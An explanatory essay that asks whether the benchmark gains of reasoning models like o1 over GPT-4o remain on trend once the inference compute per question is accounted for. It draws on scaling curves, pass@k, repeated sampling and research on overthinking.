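# Whether Reasoning-Model Gains Stay on Trend Once Inference Compute Is Counted

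## What the jump was, and what it would mean to be on trend

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024 and scored far above the company's earlier model GPT-4o on tests of mathematics, science and programming. It also used far more computation on each question. The jump could mean that AI progress sped up in late 2024, or that progress continued at its old pace and OpenAI had found a way to spend a lot more money on computing each answer. Deciding between these explanations requires being clear about what was improving at the old pace.

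### How a language model answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as much (a bit more, for very long texts). Researchers call this computation inference compute, or test-time compute. Training compute is the computation the developer uses beforehand to build the model, and it is needed only once, whereas every question uses more inference compute.

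Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, a 2025 essay from a research institute that tracks AI trends, divides ordinary training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large and varied body of text. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful to customers. Asking a model trained this way to think step by step helped somewhat, but with models like the original GPT-4, the returns fell off sharply as the chain of thought grew.

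For o1, OpenAI added a large amount of reinforcement learning, but it has published little about the method. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. The Chinese lab DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct final answers, and R1 still learned to write long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed. It does this in thinking tokens, which a model generates before its final answer. OpenAI showed users only a summary of them.

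### The headline scores

These figures come from the appendix to OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition for top US high-school students) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among people) | 11th | 89th |
| MMLU (knowledge across 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

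The percentages are pass@1 scores, meaning accuracy with one attempt per problem. On AIME, GPT-4o solved one or two problems out of fifteen, and o1 solved about eleven. (The main text of the announcement puts GPT-4o at 12%, slightly above the appendix figure, but the difference is too small to matter here.) The gains were very uneven. On MMLU, where GPT-4o had little room left to improve, o1 scored a few points higher, and on some writing tasks human judges did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o.

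Unless it noted otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal test-time compute setting, and it did not publish how much compute that was. Its chart of o1's accuracy against thinking time has no numbers on the compute axis. The appendix gives one small clue about how much extra compute could help the older model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and took the most common one, GPT-4o's score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, a gain of about four points for 64 times the computation. This is limited evidence against the idea that o1 was just GPT-4o with more compute, because majority voting is a poor way to use compute on problems that a model usually gets wrong. The wrong answers can outvote the right one.

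OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated, but the pair is still worth studying because it gives an unusually clean before-and-after comparison.

Most people saw the jump on a chart of scores by release date. In Epoch AI's 2025 charts of this kind, models without reasoning training improve slowly on a mock version of AIME, while reasoning models score well above them. On GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, the two groups barely differ. These charts don't show the compute used to get each score. That omission mattered little when models gave answers of similar length, but it matters a good deal when reasoning makes the output much longer. Epoch AI found that turning on extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied its output tokens by 10 to 20.

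### Four trends a model can be on or off

"On trend" could refer to any of these lines:

- **Score by date, at any budget.** Each model appears with the best score its developer reports, whatever that score cost.
- **Score by date, at a fixed cost per question.** Every model gets the same money or the same number of tokens.
- **Score by training compute.** The horizontal axis is the computation that went into building the model, so a better training method shows up as a point above the line.
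- **Cost of a fixed score, by date.** Here the score stays put, and the line tracks what a buyer pays to reach it.

An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose three models come out a year apart, and each scores 20 points higher with every tenfold increase in its inference budget per question.

| Model | Year | Score at 1 cent | Score at $1 | Score the developer publishes | Cost of scoring 60% |
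|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | $1.00 |
| B | 2 | 30% | 70% | 30% | $0.32 |
| C | 3 | 40% | 80% | 80% | $0.10 |

The published scores are 20%, 30% and 80%. They jump in year 3 because the developer tested the first two models at one cent and Model C at a dollar. At one cent, the three models score 20%, 30% and 40%, and at a dollar they score 60%, 70% and 80%. The cost of scoring 60% falls by the same factor of about 3.2 each year. Model C is far above the trend in published scores, which makes year 3 look extraordinary, but it is exactly on both trends that account for cost.

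Suppose instead that models A and B gain almost nothing from a bigger budget, so that at a dollar they score 22% and 33%. Model C is still on trend at one cent, but at a dollar it beats model B by 47 points, a gap that remains after accounting for cost. "Score at a fixed cost" therefore has a separate trend for each budget, and a model can be on trend at a low budget and off it at a high one. The remarks about the original GPT-4's poor use of long chains of thought suggest that the real case at least partly resembles this second version.

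o1 was clearly above the trend line for performance against training compute. Epoch AI thought it most likely that reasoning models like o1 took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. It expressed the gain as the extra training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 (the "compute-equivalent gain"). It is normal for a new model to be above this line, because better methods have been lowering the compute needed for a given performance for years. How far above the line o1 landed, and how quickly, is therefore more interesting than the fact that it was above it.

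The invented models follow a rule common in this subject: the score rises with the logarithm of the budget. The formula is S = a + b·log₁₀(C), where C is the compute spent per question and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so plotting the score against compute on such a scale gives a straight line. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that these lines make a system look better than it is. The line looks like steady progress, but each further gain of b points takes ten times as much additional compute as the last. For model C, going from 40% to 60% adds nine cents to the price of a question, and going from 60% to 80% adds another ninety.

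### Jumps measured in years

The research group AI Impacts, which searched the history of technology for sudden leaps, measures how far a leap is off trend in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and then an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years had passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts records any jump of more than ten years and calls those above a hundred "large". AI benchmarks have histories of only a few years, so a jump of two or three years on one of them would already be notable.

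By this method, model C's published score gained 50 points, or five years of progress, in one year, so it came four years early. The same number can be calculated from cost. Model C's developer spent 100 times the usual amount per question. If the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, a hundredfold fall takes log(100)/log(3.2), or about four years. A buyer who refused to pay more than a cent would have waited that long for the same result. A model is on trend at a fixed cost when its score is early by the same number of years that its cost would take to fall to the usual amount.

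Ord makes this second calculation for o3, the successor to o1. In its most expensive setting, o3 used more than 1,000 times the compute of o1's low setting on one set of puzzles. Ord estimated that costs fall by about a factor of four each year, combining a threefold improvement in algorithms with chips that get 1.4 times cheaper. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes about five years. On that reckoning, people who credited three months of work with the whole improvement were seeing results that would not be available at the cost of o1's low setting until about 2030. The yearly rate is uncertain because it comes from estimates of progress in *training*, and Ord says that inference may behave differently.

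How many years ahead of trend an invention appears depends heavily on how one draws the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. The result depends just as much on which quantity is measured. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive but, on weak evidence, no clear advance in energy per dollar. An invention can therefore depart sharply from one trend while staying roughly on trend in cost-effectiveness, as sceptics suspect o1 did.

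### Why people who argue about sudden leaps care

People have long argued over whether AI will reach and pass human ability gradually or in a leap. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects gradual but fast progress. He argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful system is easier to build and nearly as useful, so it should come first and have most of the impact. His test is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view from the historical record. It finds no convincing argument that a large leap is more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies, though it considers the question open.

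Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect something more abrupt. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), Soares predicts that people will build AI systems in many different ways, that some will improve very steeply when they first start working, and that now and then one will "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". Soares dislikes calling this a "discontinuity", and sees the disagreement as being about whether most improvement comes from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems that start out on steeper ones. The example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that was a rebuilt system, not just its predecessor AlphaGo with extra training.

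If GPT-4o could have come close to o1's scores with the same inference compute, then o1 was mostly an existing kind of system pushed further along the same trend. If GPT-4o could not have done so with any reasonable amount of compute, o1 looks like a small instance of what Soares describes. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, replying to Soares, said she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than a previous one, which fairly describes o1 compared with GPT-4o.

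Still, neither camp tied its view to exam scores. Christiano's test is about the world economy, and Soares's curves describe how a system improves as people build and train it, not how its accuracy responds to a larger budget per question. Forecasts also changed little. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 post, the forecast date for strong artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved about a year earlier when o3 appeared, to mid-2031, but it had varied between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. A commenter on the post suggested a possibility that fits neither camp very well, that reasoning training might be a trick that produces a sudden, one-time rise in benchmark scores, after which progress returns to its normal rate.

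### Three sources of gain

The simplest source is *more spending*, where the new model gets a bigger budget and moves up its own curve. But *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that models also use more tokens because people give them bigger tasks. It proposes measuring the cost of a task as a fraction of what a person would charge for it. If that fraction holds steady while the tasks get longer, the longer tasks account for the extra tokens.

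The next is *better use of the same spending*, or the fixed-budget gain, which is how much better the new model does than the old one when both get the same inference compute. The longer-thinking gain is how much more the new model improves when its budget then rises. For models B and C in the first version of the example, the 50-point jump splits into a fixed-budget gain of 10 points, measured at one cent, and a longer-thinking gain of 40.

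That split can depend on which change is made first. In the second version, where the older models can't use a bigger budget, measuring the model change at one cent still credits 10 points to the new model and 40 to the money. But giving model B the dollar first adds only 3 points, and then switching to model C adds 47. Ten points therefore come from the new model alone, three from the money alone, and the remaining 37 need both. Those 37 points can be credited to the money, which makes o1 look like a spending increase, or to the training, which makes it look like a breakthrough, and the arithmetic is correct either way. In cases like this it's more informative to compare whole curves. Forethought's essay treats a curve that has only shifted towards lower cost as a modest improvement, and one that is steeper or levels off at a higher score as a substantial one.

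A higher ceiling may mean *greater reach*, where reach is the set of problems a model can solve within some practical compute budget. Researchers usually measure reach with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k averages this over all the problems. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others has a pass@64 of 10%, while a model with a 10% chance on every problem has a pass@64 of 99.9%.

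A correct answer among many attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's grader identified the correct answers. Few tasks outside contests and formal proofs have such a grader, and 10,000 attempts cost money, so whether a problem counts as within a model's reach depends on the available checker and how much someone will pay.

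## Accuracy against thinking tokens within one model

The simplest way to measure the effect of inference compute is to vary the number of thinking tokens one model can use and plot its accuracy. Every point on the curve comes from the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain any of the rise.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI published a curve of this kind when it announced o1. One panel of the chart plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against test-time compute. In the test-time panel, the points rise along a nearly straight line.

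The horizontal axis is logarithmic and has no numbers. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), Ord reads it as covering almost exactly two orders of magnitude, so about 100 times more compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord finds a similar climb for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and calls it common on tests that need a lot of reasoning. But some combinations of model and test level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

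On Ord's reading, o1 gained 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the compute at 20% accuracy is one unit, the rest of the line looks like this:

| Accuracy | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 46 | 100 |

Each ten-point gain in accuracy requires about 2.15 times as much compute. The first ten points take just over one extra unit, and the last ten take 54, more than all the gains up to 70% combined. At this slope, o1 would reach 0% at about a fifth of a unit and 100% at about 460 units. Accuracy can't go past either limit, so the line must flatten at both ends, and the straight part is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

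### Why the line is straight

Nothing about how a language model works obviously calls for a logarithm. One explanation is that the line comes from the mix of problems on the test. Suppose that each problem has a token requirement: the model fails if it has to stop sooner, and succeeds if it can think for at least that long. Suppose also that the requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 1,000,000 tokens. Then as many problems need between 100 and 1,000 tokens as need between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on up. The range contains four tenfold steps, so each step holds 25% of the problems. With a budget of B tokens, accuracy is

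A = log₁₀(B/100) / 4,

which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, rising 25 points with every tenfold increase in B. No single problem improves gradually in this picture. The curve is a running count of the problems whose requirement falls below the budget, and its slope at any point depends on how many problems have requirements near there. If most requirements sit in the middle of the range and few at the ends, the result is an S.

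The slope therefore depends on the test as well as the model. If all the problems needed between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the same model would go from 0% to 100% with a single doubling of its budget. A person paid by the hour would also produce a straight line on jobs whose lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 10,000 minutes. That person isn't getting less efficient, since a job that takes twice as long costs only twice as much. Shrinking returns in percentage points can come entirely from the test's mix of easy and hard problems.

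Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* avoids this by plotting task length, instead of a percentage, on the vertical axis. It predicts that a model's cost will rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then faster as the model approaches its limits. Better models would be somewhat cheaper at every task length, and their costs would stay proportional up to longer tasks. The essay uses made-up data to illustrate the curve, so its shape is a guess.

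There is some evidence that models use more tokens on harder problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) measured difficulty by average accuracy across many models and found that models wrote more on harder problems in every dataset it examined. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the average response grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on puzzles that are hard for people. But over the same range of difficulty, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, and that of three other models fell to 1% or less. The number of tokens a model uses is therefore not necessarily the number it needs, and for some problems no number may be enough.

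### Retrying gives nearly the same line

Repeated short attempts can also produce this line. If a model retries a problem until a perfect checker finds a success, its chance of succeeding within k attempts is given by the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For a problem with p = 1/1,000, a hundred attempts give about a 10% chance, a thousand give 63%, and ten thousand make success almost certain. On a logarithmic axis, this curve is close to a step at around 1/p attempts, so 1/p replaces the token requirement used earlier.

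The right-hand column below shows the formula's average over all the problems, assuming that their success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1 and that each attempt uses 100 tokens.

| Token budget | Accuracy from thinking longer | Attempts the budget allows | Share solved by retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 10 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100 | 56% |
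| 100,000 | 75% | 1,000 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 98% |

The curve for retrying rises about 24 points per tenfold increase in the middle of the range and bends a little at the ends. Without labels, it would be very hard to tell the curve for a model that reasons from the curve for one that just keeps guessing.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the spread of success rates across problems shapes the average. The chance of failing every attempt at any one problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over a whole test often improves far more slowly, because a small share of problems have tiny success rates and remain unsolved long after the others are solved. They proved that if the density of success rates p near zero follows pᵇ⁻¹, the shortfall from 100% after k attempts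 shrinks like k⁻ᵇ, and that the reverse also holds under mild conditions. A smaller b means more problems with success rates near zero and slower improvement. The even logarithmic spread is the limiting case, b = 0. It needs a minimum success rate (1 in 10,000 in the example), and the shortfall disappears quickly once the number of attempts is well past 10,000.

### Shift, slope and ceiling

Ord had already written in Forethought's essay on these charts that exponentially rising compute is "the characteristic signature of brute force", though refined methods sometimes have it too. Charts of accuracy from simply retrying also look straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would hardly have taken so long to develop. But OpenAI's chart gave little evidence of this and no way to tell how much better o1 did.

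How the curve moves can distinguish one method from another. If a new model needs a third as many tokens on every problem, the whole line *shifts* to the left. In the example above, accuracy rises by about 12 points at every budget in the middle of the range. If the new model instead saves most on the hardest problems, so that the requirements run only from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the *slope* doubles from 25 to 50 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the old model would fail some problems however many tokens it used, a new model that can solve them has a higher *ceiling*.

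Ord is not very impressed by a shift, because dividing an exponential cost by a constant leaves it exponential. Ord's example of a better slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that can't affect their choice of move. At best it halves the exponent in the cost, which doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart. To illustrate a higher ceiling, Ord imagines an old approach that levels off at 40% and a new one that levels off at 80%.

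A large shift can still be worth a lot to most users. On o1's line, a model that was ten times cheaper at every point would score 30 points higher for the same money. Slopes are also easy to misread because an S-curve is steepest near the middle. The curve will usually look steeper for a model scoring 50% than for one scoring 15%, even if the two curves have the same shape. Ord asks developers to plot old and new models over overlapping budgets, ideally with brute force and human performance on the same chart.

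The level at which accuracy stops rising with more thinking tokens matters most for judging whether a new model can solve problems that earlier models couldn't. A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that search at inference time raises scores at once but "asymptotes hard", and that only a smarter model helps after that. The commenter compares this to chess, where machines could examine more positions per second than a grandmaster decades ago but still didn't solve the game, because the difficulty lay in examining the right ones. Another commenter, replying to *How well does RL scale*, doubts that GPT-4 with enormous amounts of inference compute would level off anywhere near GPT-5. Both claims are plausible, but only the first commenter cites scaling curves, which come from a 2021 paper by Jones on board games.

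### Forcing a model to think for longer or shorter

OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company varied o1's thinking time, and outside researchers soon found that the method matters a great deal. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, then controlled how long it reasoned. To cut the thinking short, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker, and the model gave its best answer so far. To prolong it, they suppressed that marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" is added and gets three.

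Extending the model's thinking past its natural stopping point raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, after which accuracy leveled off. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker too many times could send the model into repetitive loops. The test has 30 problems, so the gain is only two more correct answers. The curve up to the natural stopping point is therefore better evidence than the extension beyond it.

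Muennighoff and colleagues also tried controlling length by sampling from the model, without intervening, until a response came in under a chosen limit. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suggest that the model usually writes a short solution when its first approach is sound, and a long one when it has made mistakes and had to backtrack. For the same model on the same test, the slope changed sign depending on whether the experimenters imposed the length or selected for it. Sorting a model's answers by length is better evidence of which problems and attempts went badly than of what extra thinking would do.

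Effort settings are a third way to control thinking tokens, but they control them only loosely. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, found that high reasoning effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use only 12% more tokens and changed its score by −1.0 points, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. This is weak evidence that thinking longer doesn't help, because even on o1's AIME line, 12% more compute would have added only about 1.5 points. Another result from the same experiment is stronger evidence against gains from extra compute, since merging three runs by majority vote tripled token use and added half a point.

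### When longer thinking stops helping

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to stop at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. These are the results for the stronger one, a version of DeepSeek's R1, on 60 AIME problems:

| Thinking tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

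Doubling the budget from 2,000 tokens added 8.7 points and doubling it again added 7.3, so accuracy was nearly linear in the logarithm of the budget. The next doubling, to 16,000, added only 1.1. The paper emphasizes the dip after 12,000 tokens, but the dip is 0.9 points and a single problem on this test is worth 1.7, so there is much stronger evidence for the flattening than for the decline. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, accuracy fell further, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000.

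The best length depended strongly on the problem. On a set of 500 competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest, roughly as the token-requirement picture would predict. That picture doesn't account for the fact that a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one counting problem, the model had reached the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had changed it to 198 to correct a supposed overcount.

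Zhou and colleagues checked whether forcing the model to reason longer had caused the decline. They looked at reasoning that ran long on its own and found accuracy similar to that of forced reasoning at each length. This is weak evidence against forcing as the cause, because models write more on hard problems, so naturally long answers would be less accurate even if the extra thinking did no harm.

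*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) shows harm more directly, using tasks where the researchers expected long thinking to go wrong. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% when it thought for longer. OpenAI's o3 held fairly steady. With no set budget, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers controlled the budget. On logic puzzles, o3-mini's accuracy rose as the researchers increased its budget, but fell with answer length when they set no budget.

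Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that more thinking can reduce accuracy, but not that it usually does. Newer models still benefit from more thinking on many tasks. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to find a particular sequence in a long text, and its accuracy kept improving as its output grew. Its accuracy also improved on harder versions of the task, but didn't match its accuracy on the basic version at any budget.

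### Where to stop, and what the tokens are for

If models often keep thinking after it stops helping, the compute they use overstates the compute their scores require. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this excess in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They sampled 16 chains of thought from each of six open models on each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They cut every chain at intervals of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point where accuracy first reached its highest measured value, and answers after the full chain were 9.03 points less accurate than answers at that point.

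Those figures describe the best stopping points in hindsight, which no working system could identify in advance. They also reflect some luck, because a typical chain had around 32 cuts and each was scored on only 16 answers. If the true chance of a correct answer were 50% all the way through, the luckiest cut would still score about 75%, and the rest of the chain would look like overthinking. The loss was greatest on GPQA, at 17 points. Its questions are multiple-choice, so a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes land on the right one by chance.

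The comparison of stopping rules is more useful for measuring inference compute. With the best token limit for each question, again chosen in hindsight, the models could have matched their full-length accuracy on 35% of the token budget. The published stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of what was possible in hindsight. Still, a reasoning model running at its default length probably uses some tokens that don't improve its accuracy, and comparing it with an older model at default lengths counts those tokens as part of the compute needed for the gain.

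Tokens also differ in what they accomplish. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests people and models on a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds to gather evidence, then names the biased one. The researchers split the player's shortfall into two parts by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would win with the evidence the player collected. The gap between this win rate and that of perfect play is the loss from poor sampling, and the gap between this win rate and the player's own is the loss from poor inference.

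In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with high reasoning effort, the sampling rounds took about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens and the final decisions took 2,000 to 5,000. Yet across the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, it cut the loss from sampling by only 3.0 points, compared with 10.9 for the loss from inference. The token counts come from one model and the gains are an average over eight, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a meaningful rate. The models still had room to improve at sampling, since every one of them did worse at it than people. The extra tokens helped models weigh evidence they already had more than they helped them choose what to look at next, a difference that a single curve of accuracy against total tokens would hide.

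### From one model's curve to the trend between models

A within-model curve is most useful for estimating how much accuracy extra compute adds. On AIME, o1 gains 15 points from a little over three times the compute. A rival model that beats o1 by 15 points with three times the compute may therefore be no better at equal compute. The estimate applies only to that model, that test and the range of budgets measured. For example, the R1 model's gains up to 8,000 tokens would have been a very poor guide to its gains beyond that point.

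The curve also doesn't show how costs change over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Even if the last ten points on a model's curve are expensive at release, that price can be a poor guide to what the same score will cost a year later.

Because the axis numbers are missing, o1's chart doesn't show whether o1 beats GPT-4o at equal token budgets. At the left end of the chart, o1 scores roughly 20% on AIME, against 9% for GPT-4o. If o1's largest budget was 50,000 tokens per problem, the left end would be 500 tokens, about the length of an ordinary written solution. The fixed-budget gain would then be around 11 points, with the other 60 coming from longer thinking. If the largest budget was 1,000,000 tokens, the left end would be 10,000, far more than a normal GPT-4o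 answer uses, and o1 might have no advantage at equal length. Telling these cases apart requires a curve for GPT-4o over the same range of budgets.

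## Older models given many attempts at the same cost

GPT-4o writes a few hundred tokens and stops, with no setting for longer reasoning. The usual way to give it as much compute as o1 is repeated sampling, which means asking it the same question many times. Whether it then matches o1 depends on how one measures compute and how one picks a single answer from the samples.

### What counts as the same cost

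Counting attempts is the easiest way to measure inference compute but also the worst, because methods that make the same number of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) compares four ways of combining answers, each of which generates 12 answers per question. Taking the most common answer used 15,763 tokens per question. Two methods in which models read each other's answers used about twice as many, and the paper's proposed method used 65,071.

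Counting tokens is much better, as long as the count includes thinking tokens. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), these made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a reasoning run, so counting only the visible text would miss nearly all of it.

But a token count hides the size of the model. A token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost nine times as much arithmetic as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimated the arithmetic with this formula:

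operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

Width is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token, and context length is the number of tokens already in the text. Because of the second term, later tokens take more arithmetic. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, one 30,000-token chain of thought takes about 27% more arithmetic than thirty separate 1,000-token answers. The formula counts the work of processing the question only once, however many answers follow, because the attempts can share it.

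The number of arithmetic operations is also a crude measure of cost. Chips run most efficiently when they process many texts at once, which suits repeated sampling, whereas a single long chain of reasoning has to be generated one token at a time. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the number of operations for GPT-4o and o1, because the company hasn't published the models' sizes.

That often leaves dollars as the basis for comparison. Prices reflect model size, but they also include a profit margin that buyers can't see. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) estimated costs from prices by assuming that providers charge 25% more than they spend. If a company took a bigger margin on its reasoning model than on its older one, an equal-dollar trial would favor the older model for reasons unrelated to the technology. Discounts for cached prompts, meaning text the provider has already processed, further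 complicate the comparison because they mostly help methods that repeatedly send the same long history.

Users notice how long a model takes to answer. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* (2024), o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle and GPT-4o took 0.3, so o1-preview took fourteen times as long. But waiting time leaves out most of the compute used in repeated sampling, because thirty attempts can run in parallel and finish in about the time of one.

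Tokens are probably the fairest unit for comparing two models of the same size. When the sizes are secret, dollars are the best unit available, with some allowance for the providers' profit margins.

### Thirty short answers against one long one

Suppose a reasoning model generates 30,000 tokens for one answer, and an older, non-reasoning model of the same size generates 1,000 tokens for each of 30 answers. If the older model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, so at least one answer is correct 95.8% of the time. With a 2% chance per attempt, that falls to 45.5%.

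If the reasoning model solves the problem 70% of the time, the older model needs about a 3.9% chance per attempt to match it. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give a general rule for such choices. For a method that succeeds with probability p at cost c, calculate

−ln(1 − p) / c

and, if the budget is large enough to allow many repeats, keep repeating the method with the highest value. With costs in thousands of tokens, the reasoning model gets 0.040. The older model gets 0.105 if its chance is 10%, and 0.020 if its chance is 2%. So the same older model can be more than twice as good a buy on one problem and half as good on another.

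The rule applies to each problem separately. As with pass@k, the average score on a test is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the successes are spread over all the problems or confined to a few.

### Picking the right answer

All these figures assume a perfect checker, which recognises a correct answer whenever one appears, but most questions have no such checker. Papers often call the score with a perfect checker "best-of-n", which in that usage means the same as pass@n. Others use "best-of-n" for keeping whichever answer an imperfect scorer rates highest.

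In the 10% example, about three of the 30 answers are right. Choosing one at random gives 10% accuracy, the same as a single attempt, so the other 29,000 tokens don't improve the result.

Majority voting works better when the wrong answers are scattered. If every wrong answer is different, the right one wins whenever it turns up at least twice, which happens 82% of the time. But models tend to repeat the same mistakes. If one particular wrong answer has a 20% chance on each attempt and the other errors are scattered, the right answer wins the vote only about 16% of the time. Extra attempts make this worse, because the model's most likely answer, which is wrong here, wins more reliably in a larger sample. With 300 attempts, the right answer is almost certain to appear at least once, but it wins the vote less than 0.1% of the time.

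Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers to the same problem agree in Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version agreed 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has only four options, the figures were 65% and 77%. Althoubi also cites work by Bahuguna in which voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond problems for one small model and 65.7% for another.

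### Ten thousand attempts

Repeated sampling had already produced impressive results before o1 came out. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models and measured coverage (pass@k), the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Coverage kept rising as the number of answers grew over four orders of magnitude, often nearly linearly with the logarithm of that number. Differences in success rate between problems would produce this pattern.

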